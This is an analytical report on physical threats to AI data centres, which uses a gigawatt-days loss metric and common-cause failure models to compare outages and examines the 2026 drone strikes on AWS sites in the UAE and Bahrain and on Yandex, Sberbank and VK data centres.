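# Physical threats to AI data centres: sabotage, natural hazards and electromagnetic events compared

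## What an AI data centre needs to keep running, and how its loss is measured

An AI data centre is a site that uses most of its electricity to power chips that train or run large AI models. The largest draw hundreds of megawatts or more, as much as a mid-sized city. Physical threats to these sites include deliberate acts (drone strikes, arson, the cutting of cables), natural hazards (heatwaves, solar storms), faults on the electricity grid, and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere. These causes have little in common, but they can be compared because they all result in the loss of a site's power, cooling, network links or building.

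On 1 March 2026 Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East. According to the Brookings paper *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power delivery, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. These were cloud facilities, but a giant AI campus depends on the same systems and packs them more tightly.

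### From the grid to the chips

High-voltage lines bring power to a large site's substation, where large power transformers step the voltage down. Switchgear (the breakers and switches that connect and isolate circuits) divides the supply among the buildings, and smaller transformers reduce the voltage again to a few hundred volts. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries and electronics power the equipment after a grid disturbance until the backup generators start. Power supplies in the racks convert the current to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to roughly one volt.

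UPS batteries usually last a few minutes. That is enough if the generators start, since a diesel generator normally takes up the load within about a minute. Operators commonly store a day or two of fuel. The UPS also largely determines whether a site stays connected to the grid through a voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second, an ability engineers call ride-through.

At some AI data centres, a grid outage means a partial shutdown even when every backup generator starts, because the generators can't meet the site's peak demand. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the largest AI data centres through satellite images and permits, including air quality permits, which often list every generator. Its *Methodology* reports that backup capacity often matches peak demand but is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. A likely reason is that pausing a training run costs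 the operator less than buying a second gigawatt of supply.

### From the chips to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Racks of AI chips draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and expects a further fourfold rise by 2027.

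In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and picks up their heat. A heat exchanger passes that heat to a second loop of water, and pumps push the water to chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers outside, where fans release the heat into the air. Removing 1 gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10°C requires a flow of about 24 tonnes per second.

The cooling pumps and fans also run on electricity. Epoch AI puts total facility power 20–50% above IT power, the power for the computing hardware alone, and cooling makes up much of the difference. A site that loses grid power therefore loses cooling too, unless its backup supply covers both the hardware and the cooling. Even with grid power, a site must shut down if the pumps stop, because racks at these densities heat up fast.

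| What the site loses | Within seconds | Within minutes | Within days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | Batteries take the load and the generators start | Generators carry what they can; the rest shuts down | Running time depends on fuel deliveries |
| UPS | Servers stop at the next serious voltage dip | Engineers may bypass the failed unit | The site runs without protection until repair |
| Generators | No effect while the grid holds | In a grid outage the batteries run flat and the site stops | Any long grid outage becomes a full shutdown |
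| Cooling | Chip temperatures climb and the chips slow down | Protective controls switch the racks off | The halls stand idle with power available |
| Network links | Users lose service | Training inside the site can often continue | New data and finished work cannot move |
| Building | Fire, blast or water stops the affected halls | Fire crews may cut power to halls next door | Inspection and drying begin; rebuilding takes months |

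The times are typical orders of magnitude and vary with the site's design. Some sites put their coolant pumps on the UPS, which keeps coolant flowing for minutes after a power failure. Others have their own gas-fired power plant, so a grid outage affects them differently, but they depend on a fuel line that can also fail.

### How long the parts take to replace

An event's severity depends more on how long recovery takes than on how dramatic the event looks. Recovery takes an hour after a breaker trips but can take years after a transformer is destroyed.

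Large power transformers are the worst case for replacement. Makers design each one for a specific project and test it individually, and CWIEME Berlin, an electrical manufacturing trade fair, notes that factories cannot mass-produce them. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* reports average lead times in the second quarter of 2025 of 128 weeks for power transformers, 143 weeks for the step-up units that raise a power station's output to transmission voltage, and 44 weeks for switchgear. pv magazine USA (2026) later cited PwC analysts who put waits for high-capacity units at up to four years. Wood Mackenzie also estimated that imports would make up 80% of US power transformer supply in 2025.

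Some estimates are lower. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker interviewed in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, denies that there is any shortage and offers delivery in 12 to 14 months. He has an interest in saying so, and he counts only from when the buyer approves the engineering drawings. The magazine considers his account hard to check. Even by his estimate, a data centre's chips could sit idle for a year or more while it waits for a transformer.

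These lead times are for new orders. An owner who loses one transformer may get a replacement sooner if the local utility has a spare or a manufacturer diverts a unit from a less urgent project. If an event destroys dozens of transformers, spares run out and the replacement orders join the same queue, so the published lead time is closer to a minimum.

Generators from the main makers can take as long as 107 weeks to arrive, according to Koppelman, Daldrup and colleagues in Hunterbrook Media. A fund affiliated with Hunterbrook had bet on the share price of Generac, a rival maker that the article presents as the faster option. Generac itself claims lead times of under 35 weeks for open sets and under 50 for packaged ones, according to Data Center Frontier's *Generators, Gas, and Grid Strategy*. Operators can also rent mobile generators, at least for a fraction of a large site's load, so losing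 a generator is less disruptive than losing a transformer.

Manufacturing time and competition for production capacity both limit how quickly chips can be replaced. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships, and package them with their memory about 8 weeks before. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so a sudden order for a campus's worth of chips would have to displace other orders. *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp, gives the IEA's lead times as one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines, which matter to sites that generate their own power.

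### How concentrated AI computing is

A long repair matters more if the site holds a large share of existing AI computing capacity. In late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest made up about 28% of that capacity. The table gives computing capacity as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Share of the 15.7 GW | Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) |
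|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 7.9% | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 6.6% | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 5.2% | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 4.3% | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 4.1% | 769,000 |

These are outside estimates, and they change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

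The 99 sites hold only part of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covers 46% of deployed AI computing, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. If computing is roughly proportional to power, the top five sites together hold about 13% of the global total, with a plausible range of 8% to 22%, so losing one of them would not stop AI development worldwide.

One large site can equal a large share of a single company's computing capacity. OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to company disclosures reported in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a 1-gigawatt site would have equalled more than half of its fleet. Colossus 2 now has more computing capacity than Anthropic used in total in December 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 1.19 million H100 equivalents in its median estimate. This comparison somewhat overstates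 the site's relative size, because developers' fleets have grown a great deal since then, but sites have grown too. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, with a pause likely until late 2027.

Ownership is even more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. For physical threats, location matters more than ownership, because one owner can spread its chips over many places. Texas has 15 of the tracked sites, and Ohio and Virginia have 7 each, so a regional grid failure could affect several sites at once.

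### Interrupted work, destroyed equipment and lost data

An outage can interrupt work, destroy equipment or cause data loss. Interruption is the mildest harm, because the chips are intact and the site resumes work when power and cooling return. If equipment is destroyed, the site stays down until replacements arrive, even if the grid recovers quickly. Lost data may be impossible to replace unless someone has already stored a copy elsewhere.

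An interrupted training run can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. A clean restart needs the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, the position in the training data and the state of the random number generators. With a common setup, this comes to about 12 bytes per weight, or 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights.

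Saving takes time, so an operator has to choose how often to do it. If each save holds up training for a time *s*, and failures come every *M* on average, a standard approximation puts the best interval between saves at √(2*sM*). With a one-minute save and a failure every three hours, that is about 19 minutes. Operators already save often because some part fails every few hours in a cluster with tens of thousands of chips, and the same saves limit the work lost to sabotage or storms. A run that stops without warning loses, on average, half an interval of work (here under ten minutes) plus the time it takes to restart.

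A checkpoint saves a training run's progress, but the developer still needs chips to continue it. If a fire destroys the chips, the run can resume only on a comparable cluster that is free, unless the developer already trains across several sites. If the fire also destroys the only copy of the checkpoint, the run is lost. Checkpoints don't help with inference, the work of answering users' requests, because it has no long-running state worth saving, so users lose the service. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference and the other half to research and training.

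### The reference campus and gigawatt-days lost

Comparing a heatwave with a missile requires a fixed site and a unit of loss. The site used here is a hypothetical 1-gigawatt campus, measured by IT power and called the reference campus. It would hold the equivalent of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 million H100 chips at the densities in the table above. It would cost $38 billion to build under the cost model in Epoch AI's documentation, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works.

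This report measures loss in gigawatt-days, calculated by multiplying the capacity out of service, in gigawatts, by the number of days it is out. If 30% of the 1-gigawatt reference campus is out for 90 days, the loss is 0.3 × 90 = 27 gigawatt-days. When a site recovers in steps, the losses from each step are added together. If the campus is fully out for ten days and then runs at half capacity for twenty, the loss is 10 + 10 = 20 gigawatt-days.

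Replacement time strongly affects the loss in gigawatt-days. A two-hour blackout of the entire campus causes a loss of 0.08 gigawatt-days. Suppose instead that a transformer feeding a quarter of the campus fails beyond repair, with no spare and no way to reroute the power. At the 128-week average lead time, the loss is 0.25 × 896 = 224 gigawatt-days, nearly three thousand times as much, although the other three quarters of the site kept running. With the broker's 12 to 14 months, it would be roughly 91 to 107. The disagreement over transformer lead times therefore changes the estimated severity by a factor of two or more.

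Gigawatt-days measure lost capacity rather than lost use, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. They also don't distinguish idle chips from ruined ones. A 27-gigawatt-day loss costs much less if the 300 megawatts of hardware survives than if it burns, since replacing that hardware would cost about $7.8 billion at the prices above. Gigawatt-days also exclude lost data, so equipment cost and data loss should be reported separately.

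### Likelihood, expected loss and shared causes

Severity is half of a risk, and likelihood is the other half. For natural hazards, engineers usually express it as a return period: the average time between events of at least a given size. An event with a return period of *T* years has a probability of 1/*T* in any one year. The chance that a year passes without it is 1 − 1/*T*, and the chance that *n* years in a row do so is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. What remains is the probability of at least one event in *n* years:

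1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*n*

A 100-year event has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, including the next. The chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Over a century it is 63% rather than 100%, because some centuries have more than one such event and others have none.

The formula holds only if the yearly probability stays the same and one year's outcome does not affect the next. These assumptions are acceptable for many natural hazards, though a warming climate shortens the return period of extreme heat. They fit attacks poorly, because a data centre may face almost no risk of a drone strike for twenty years and then a high risk for three months, and no single return period describes both.

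Expected annual loss joins likelihood and severity. It is the yearly probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause, summed over events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference campus faces three:

- a half-day blackout of the whole site, once in 5 years on average: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 gigawatt-days a year
- the 27-gigawatt-day event, once in 100 years: 0.01 × 27 = 0.27
- the 224-gigawatt-day transformer failure, once in 1,000 years: 0.001 × 224 = 0.22

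The total is about 0.6 gigawatt-days a year. Blackouts contribute a sixth of it. The rest comes from events that most staff at the site will never see, and whose probabilities are the hardest to estimate. If the 1,000-year figure should be 200 years, the total more than doubles.

Backups lower these probabilities only to the extent that they fail independently. If two power feeds are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. But if a tenth of each feed's downtime comes from events that take out both, such as a fire in a shared cable tunnel, both are down about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event disables several units meant to back each other up.

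The same thing happens between sites, where it may not be visible in an average. Suppose twenty reference campuses each have a 1% yearly chance of a ten-day outage. The expected annual loss is 2 gigawatt-days whether or not the outages are independent. If they are independent, about one year in five or six has an outage, nearly always at a single campus, and the other nineteen can take on some of its work. If one cause always shuts down all twenty together, only one year in a hundred has an outage, but the loss that year is 200 gigawatt-days and no campus is still running to take on the work.

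## The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, 2026

In March 2026 a single attacker disabled several data centres that Amazon had built to back each other up. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, has one region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and another in Bahrain. It divides each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres that it keeps separate so that one zone can fail without affecting the others. By 1 April the Bahrain region was out of service and two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired. In September Amazon announced that it could not restore some of the data, and in mid-November it still listed major outages in both regions.

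The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Other attacks on data centres followed later that year.

### The strikes and Amazon's forecasts

On Saturday 28 February, US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Israel and the Gulf states. Amazon's first fault began at 12:51 UTC the next day in one UAE zone, according to Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), the status log of a networking company that uses AWS. Amazon first described a localised power issue. According to 404 Media, it then reported that objects had hit the data centre and started a fire, and that the fire department had shut off the mains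 and the generators. By the following day, a second UAE zone was also down.

Problems in Bahrain began at 05:56 UTC on 2 March, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), which reproduces Amazon's posts with their times. It was still the evening of 1 March in Seattle, where Amazon is based, which may be why many accounts date all three strikes to 1 March. The Stack noted that Amazon did not mention drones until 00:22 UTC on 3 March, nearly 36 hours after it first reported problems. Amazon then confirmed that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that another had landed close to one in Bahrain.

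Amazon's forecasts grew longer as it learned more about the damage.

| Date | What Amazon told customers about recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:03 UTC | Many hours (Bahrain) |
| 2 March, 14:23 UTC | At least a day (Bahrain) |
| 3 March, 00:22 UTC | "Prolonged", with no date (both regions) |
| 30 April | Several months (both regions) |
| 15 September | No recovery of data held only in Bahrain or only in one UAE zone |

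The Bahrain region kept running after the first strike because its other zones still worked. Amazon's September statement dates the disruption of a second zone to April, but customers noticed it earlier. Alkira recorded faults in a second zone in a post of 24 March. The database company MongoDB warned on 26 March that its customers' databases in Bahrain might not work normally, and on 1 April that they were not operational (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, an article on the Czech news portal Centrum.cz, relays reports of drone activity on 24 March and of a fire on 1 April at a Bahrain site linked to AWS. Most likely, the second zone began to fail in late March and Amazon's date marks the loss of the whole region.

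In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain again, this time with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's September statement mentions only the events of March and April. The Bahrain region was already offline in July, so a successful strike would not have visibly affected service, though it could have destroyed hardware that Amazon still hoped to repair.

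Amazon issued its two final assessments on 15 September, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). For Bahrain, Amazon wrote that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" and that it had exhausted every option for restoring what customers had not moved. It promised a further update in early 2027. For the UAE, it stopped trying to recover data held only in the zone it calls mec1-az2 and continued to work on the other two zones. One of these, mec1-az1, had been operating normally in March, but the September statement lists it as affected without explaining why.

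Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* includes a copy of Amazon's status dashboard from 18 November that still shows a major outage in both the UAE and Bahrain regions. By then the UAE disruption had lasted 262 days and the whole Bahrain region had been down for at least 231. Some outage records make the incidents look much less severe. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, and MongoDB marked its own incident as resolved in September while saying that it was still going on. Anyone who estimates severity from such databases should check whether "resolved" means that service was restored.

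Amazon does not publish the power capacity of these sites, so nobody outside the company can calculate the loss in gigawatt-days. In a site-wide outage as long as Bahrain's, the reference campus would lose 231 gigawatt-days, slightly more than the 224 in the earlier transformer example.

### What held up the repairs

Amazon reported damage to structures and power delivery, and water damage from fire suppression. In its posts on Bahrain, it also said that recovery required repairs to cooling systems, coordination with local authorities and checks that staff could work safely. Amazon has not disclosed which of these caused the longest delay, so any ranking of them by delay is an inference.

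Lack of power seems to have been the main limit on recovery in the first hours and days. Amazon said on 2 March that servers in the damaged Bahrain zone would take longer to recover because the power was still off. In the UAE, the fire department cut the power, which would have stopped even servers undamaged by the drone or the fire. But crews can usually reconnect an undamaged electrical system within days, so an outage of many months needs another explanation. The strikes may have destroyed switchgear or transformers. Wood Mackenzie puts the average lead time for switchgear at 44 weeks, which is longer than the whole outage up to mid-November. Amazon has not disclosed whether it lost any such equipment.

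The first strikes seem to have destroyed too few servers to explain the delay. According to an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider and reported by Centrum.cz, a direct hit on a building in Dubai put 14 server racks out of action and affected another five. The building also had significant structural damage, flooding and a cooling failure. At 30 kilowatts each, the low end for AI racks, 19 racks would draw less than 0.6 megawatts, and Amazon could replace them quickly. The document describes the hit on a second Dubai building as indirect, with a smaller fire, although Amazon said publicly that both UAE strikes were direct.

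That count may have missed much of the eventual damage, because water can ruin electronics that look intact at first. Corrosion continues after the floor is dry, and engineers must inspect wet power equipment before switching it back on. Techzine's *Attacks in the Middle East affect AWS infrastructure (update)* reported on 3 March that, according to Amazon, water damage was making recovery difficult. Structural damage adds to the delay, since nobody can dry, test or replace equipment in a building that may not be safe to enter.

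The war itself probably prolonged the outage as much as any of this. The damaged Bahrain zone had suffered only a near miss, yet it was still out of service three weeks later, when the second zone began to fail. Amazon then had two damaged zones in a country still under attack. Centrum.cz also points to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment.

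Apart from the time needed for repairs, customers who had no other copy of their data lost it permanently. Amazon wrote that it was "unable to restore access" to the data, which doesn't establish whether the strikes destroyed the drives or left them too damaged to read.

### Why separate zones failed together

Amazon gives each zone its own power, cooling and network connections. The zones of a region are typically spread over about 100 kilometres, according to Centrum.cz. This separation is enough to keep a fire, a flooded basement or a failed substation from affecting more than one zone, but it offers little protection against an attacker whose drones can cross the Gulf and who has a reason to hit all of the company's sites.

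The intact UAE zone could not simply take over from the two damaged ones. Many databases keep three copies of their data, one per zone, and accept changes only when a majority of the copies can communicate. They continue to work after losing one copy, but if two are lost, the remaining copy stops accepting changes because the others may only be out of contact. MongoDB therefore advised affected customers to add copies in another region to restore the majority. Amazon reported that some of its own services in the healthy zone also suffered because they relied on the damaged zones, and it limited how many new servers customers could start in the UAE region.

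A short calculation shows how much the redundancy depends on independence. Suppose each of three zones has a probability *p* of a long outage in any one year, and that they fail independently. The chance of losing at least two in the year is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

The first term covers the three ways to lose exactly two zones, and the second covers the loss of all three. With *p* = 1%, the probability is 0.03%, or about once in 3,400 years.

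Now suppose instead that every long outage comes from military campaigns. A campaign reaches the area with a yearly probability *c* and, when it does, disables each zone with probability *h*. The chance of losing at least two becomes

*c* × [3*h*²(1 − *h*) + *h*³]

With *c* = 2% and *h* = 50%, each zone still has a 1% chance of an outage per year, but the chance of losing at least two is now 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, about 34 times as high as before. The table also includes a mixed case, in which a tenth of each zone's risk comes from campaigns and the rest is independent. All the inputs are invented.

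| Source of the outages | Chance per zone per year | At least two zones lost | All three lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 1% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| One tenth from a shared cause | 1% | 0.12% | 0.025% |
| Shared cause only | 1% | 1% | 0.25% |

An operator who examines the zones one at a time would see the same 1% risk in every row. In the mixed case, a threat that makes up only a tenth of each zone's risk makes a double loss four times as likely. The figures also average over peace and war. Once a campaign has begun, *c* is effectively 1, and the chance of losing at least two zones in this example is 50%. The chance is higher if the attacker deliberately attacks one company's sites one after another.

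The calculation counts zones lost in the same year, whether or not they are down at the same time. Two one-day outages that start on random dates in a year have about a 0.5% chance of overlapping. If each lasts six months, the chance is about 75%. Slow repairs therefore weaken redundancy even when strikes come weeks apart, as in Bahrain, where the second zone began to fail while the first was still down.

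### Customers who recovered and customers who lost data

The customers who did best had a working copy of their systems in another region, or quickly made one. MongoDB expected little or no impact for customers who had already spread their databases across several regions. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company, went down after the strikes, moved its systems to other AWS regions overnight and announced a full recovery the next day, according to Centrum.cz.

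Amazon's customers in Bahrain had about three weeks between the first strike and the first signs of trouble in the second zone. Most of them left before the region failed, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. In the first hours after the strike, Amazon recommended moving work to the undamaged Bahrain zones, and it did not suggest copying data out of the region until later on 2 March. A customer who followed only the first recommendation would have lost service again within weeks.

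Customers who kept their data only in Bahrain fared worst. By 1 April, MongoDB's customers there could not move their databases, make backups or restore from them. Neither Amazon nor the press has published how many customers in either country lost data, or how much data they lost.

*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes government agencies, banks and healthcare providers that are required to keep their data inside national borders. They could not lawfully move it to a working region abroad, so they had to wait out the disruption. Such rules protect data from foreign courts and governments, but here they also concentrated the risk, because every permitted copy was in a country under attack.

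The strikes' effect on banking is less clear. Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank had interruptions to their digital services, but The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that the link to AWS was unconfirmed. According to The Stack, an unnamed source had told Reuters on 2 March that the outage was affecting financial institutions that rely on AWS.

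Amazon also lost revenue by waiving usage charges for March, worth an estimated $150 million, and it was still not billing customers in the two regions at the end of April, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

### AI workloads on the sites

Amazon has not disclosed what AI work, if any, ran in the damaged buildings. They were general cloud facilities, and the Gulf's very large AI projects are at other sites. The largest under construction is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. It is the 1-gigawatt first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, and its first 200 megawatts are due in the last quarter of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

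Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the US military uses AWS, in part to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work. This does not show that Claude was running in the Gulf, and Kahn adds that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected military computing. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor cited by Tom's Hardware, said that the more sensitive government workloads stay in facilities in the United States, but that the strikes might have affected some contractor and non-operational data at the damaged sites.

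The case is therefore better evidence about buildings, repairs and backups than about AI. Amazon's customers could recover because other regions had spare servers. A similar strike on an AI campus would be harder to recover from, because few companies have a spare gigawatt of AI computing on which to resume from a checkpoint.

### Iran's stated reasons

Iran's Fars News Agency claimed on Telegram that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility because such centres support "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". According to Tom's Hardware, the Revolutionary Guards similarly claimed that they chose the site because AWS hosts US military workloads there. Amazon declined to comment. Both claims came after the event and concern only Bahrain, where the drone landed near the facility. They do not explain the two direct hits in the UAE. Iran may have aimed at all three sites,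 or it may have found a justification afterwards for damage from a wider barrage.

Later Iranian statements leave less doubt about intent. In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies as potential targets, including US technology firms and G42. EnterpriseAM reports that in October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and investors in the region against giving money, land or energy to AI and data companies that he accuses of aiding attacks on Iran. In November *سایه جنگ بر زیرساخت‌های هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, an article from Iran's Mehr News Agency, argued that a data centre serving military as well as economic purposes no longer has the immunity of a civilian site.

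If the March damage came from a general barrage, a site's risk of another strike depends mostly on what stands near it, such as ports and military bases. If Iran selects data centres for their owners and customers, moving one away from a military base helps less, and a company's sites in different Gulf states share the same risk. The list of companies and the October warning make deliberate selection more plausible in any future fighting, whether or not Iran selected data centres in March.

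## The strikes on Russian and Ukrainian data centres, autumn 2026

It is still unclear whether Iran meant to hit data centres in March, but there is less doubt about Russia and Ukraine. From September 2026 Russia's Defence Ministry announced attacks on Ukrainian data centres, and in October President Volodymyr Zelensky described Ukraine's strikes as a response in kind. Ukrainian drones hit three sites owned by Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, a widely used taxi app and an AI assistant. They then hit a data centre owned by Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and another serving the social network VKontakte.

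### The exchange of strikes

On 23 September a Russian attack damaged a Kyiv data centre housing equipment of the internet provider UTELS, and about 100,000 households lost internet access, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). The same day an attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the hosting company MiroHost. By early October Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

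Russia's Defence Ministry claimed that the sites processed intelligence or supplied the armed forces with fast internet, according to CNews, a Russian technology news site. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that this infrastructure carries missile and drone alerts to civilians and is not a military target, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

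Ukraine's first strike came on 8 October, fifteen days after the attacks of 23 September. Drones started a fire at Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, and the company suspended all operations there. A strike on 9 October disabled several modules, or separate sections, of its Kaluga site, and another on 11 October shut down its Vladimir site completely. The Kyiv Independent's *Third Yandex data center in Russia shut down following reported drone attack* collects these accounts from Yandex. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the drones, also claimed that several Kaluga modules were out of action. Interfax-Ukraine's *Fire Point* (2026) reports that the company described Kaluga as Yandex's largest data centre, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, but Yandex says Sasovo is its largest.

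On 14 October drones attacked Sberbank's data centre in Balakovo. The bank confirmed the attack and said all its services were running normally, which would be unsurprising if the building was still empty. Accounts differ on whether it was. The Kyiv Independent describes the site as under construction. CNews expects completion in 2027 but also counts Balakovo among the bank's three existing data centres. ServerNews, another Russian technology publication, reports that Sberbank has been building there since 2021, is opening the site in stages and plans to finish all seven modules in 2030, which probably explains the discrepancy. Part of the site may therefore have been in use, and the bank did not say whether the drones damaged that part.

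VK, the owner of VKontakte, confirmed on 18 October that drones had attacked one of its data centres but said its services were available as usual. Fire Point claimed serious damage. An independent measurement by the monitoring group NetBlocks suggests that VK's statement was at best incomplete. It showed that the company's network connectivity had fallen to 56% of normal, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia's Leningrad region* (2026). This figure does not measure the share of users who lost service. The attack also damaged the local electricity network, so the disruption may not have come from the data centre itself, as Cybernews' *Ukrainian drones hit VK data center and Ozon warehouse near St. Petersburg* points out.

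The October strikes reportedly also affected a site of Russia's Federal Tax Service. Russia continued its own attacks, and on 2 December its Defence Ministry claimed a drone strike on a data centre in Dnipro, again alleging military use. CNews had no information on the damage.

### The AI computers at Sasovo and Vladimir

Yandex trains AI models on three supercomputers. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026) reports, citing Yandex's 2021 specifications, that Chervonenkis had 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips and Lyapunov had 1,096, a total of 2,688. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so the two Sasovo machines together match roughly 850 H100s, about a thousandth of the reference campus.

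The three Yandex machines matter far more within Russia. They are among the country's six largest supercomputers, according to a list by the Russian-language outlet T-invariant cited in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*.

In an early report, Tom's Hardware judged from the size of the Sasovo fire that the machines had little chance of surviving. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), T-invariant concluded that all three were out of action indefinitely because soot had entered the server racks and caused short circuits. T-invariant said that cleaning could take up to half a year and that replacing the damaged chips under sanctions would take years.

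Yandex contradicted much of this on 26 October. It claimed that all three machines had survived and that it was moving them to new sites, the business newspaper Vedomosti reported, but it gave no restart date, according to CNews. Yandex knows the state of its machines best, but it has customers and investors to reassure. The machines had stopped by both accounts, so the two at Sasovo lost at least 18 days of work. At roughly 0.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, the pair draws about 2 megawatts. The loss up to 26 October was about 0.04 gigawatt-days, as much as the reference campus would lose in an hour.

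The strikes also cut AI capacity outside the supercomputers. Valery Stromov, who runs Yandex's AI assistant business, told Forbes in September that the same servers answer users' requests by day and train models at night. When a data centre full of such servers stops, it disrupts both. Yandex has not disclosed how much capacity it lost at Kaluga, or for how long, but each month with all 63 megawatts out of service would add 1.9 gigawatt-days of lost capacity.

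Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology, told The Kyiv Independent that the strikes would set Russian AI back significantly. Mint's *Decoded* (2026) reports that Connor Martin, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers the long-term effect uncertain. If the three supercomputers did survive, Martin's caution looks more justified.

### Preparing to lose one site or several

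Yandex had run drills for an accident that disabled one of its six data centres, but it then lost the use of all or part of three within four days, according to an Associated Press article in Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Fire Point and CNews put the number of affected data centres at five. A source familiar with Yandex's systems told the news outlet The Bell that the company could cope without one data centre, would have serious problems without two, and might be unable to run its core services without three.

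The difficulty grows quickly because each lost site leaves less capacity for the same load. If a company has *N* sites of equal size and loses *k* of them, the others can carry the whole load only if the load used at most (*N* − *k*)/*N* of total capacity beforehand.

| Sites lost | Highest safe load with six sites | Highest safe load with five sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 60% |
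| 3 | 50% | 40% |

A company with six sites can prepare for the loss of one by leaving a sixth of its capacity free. To prepare for the loss of three, it must leave half free. This works only if the surviving sites already hold copies of the data and can run any of the company's services.

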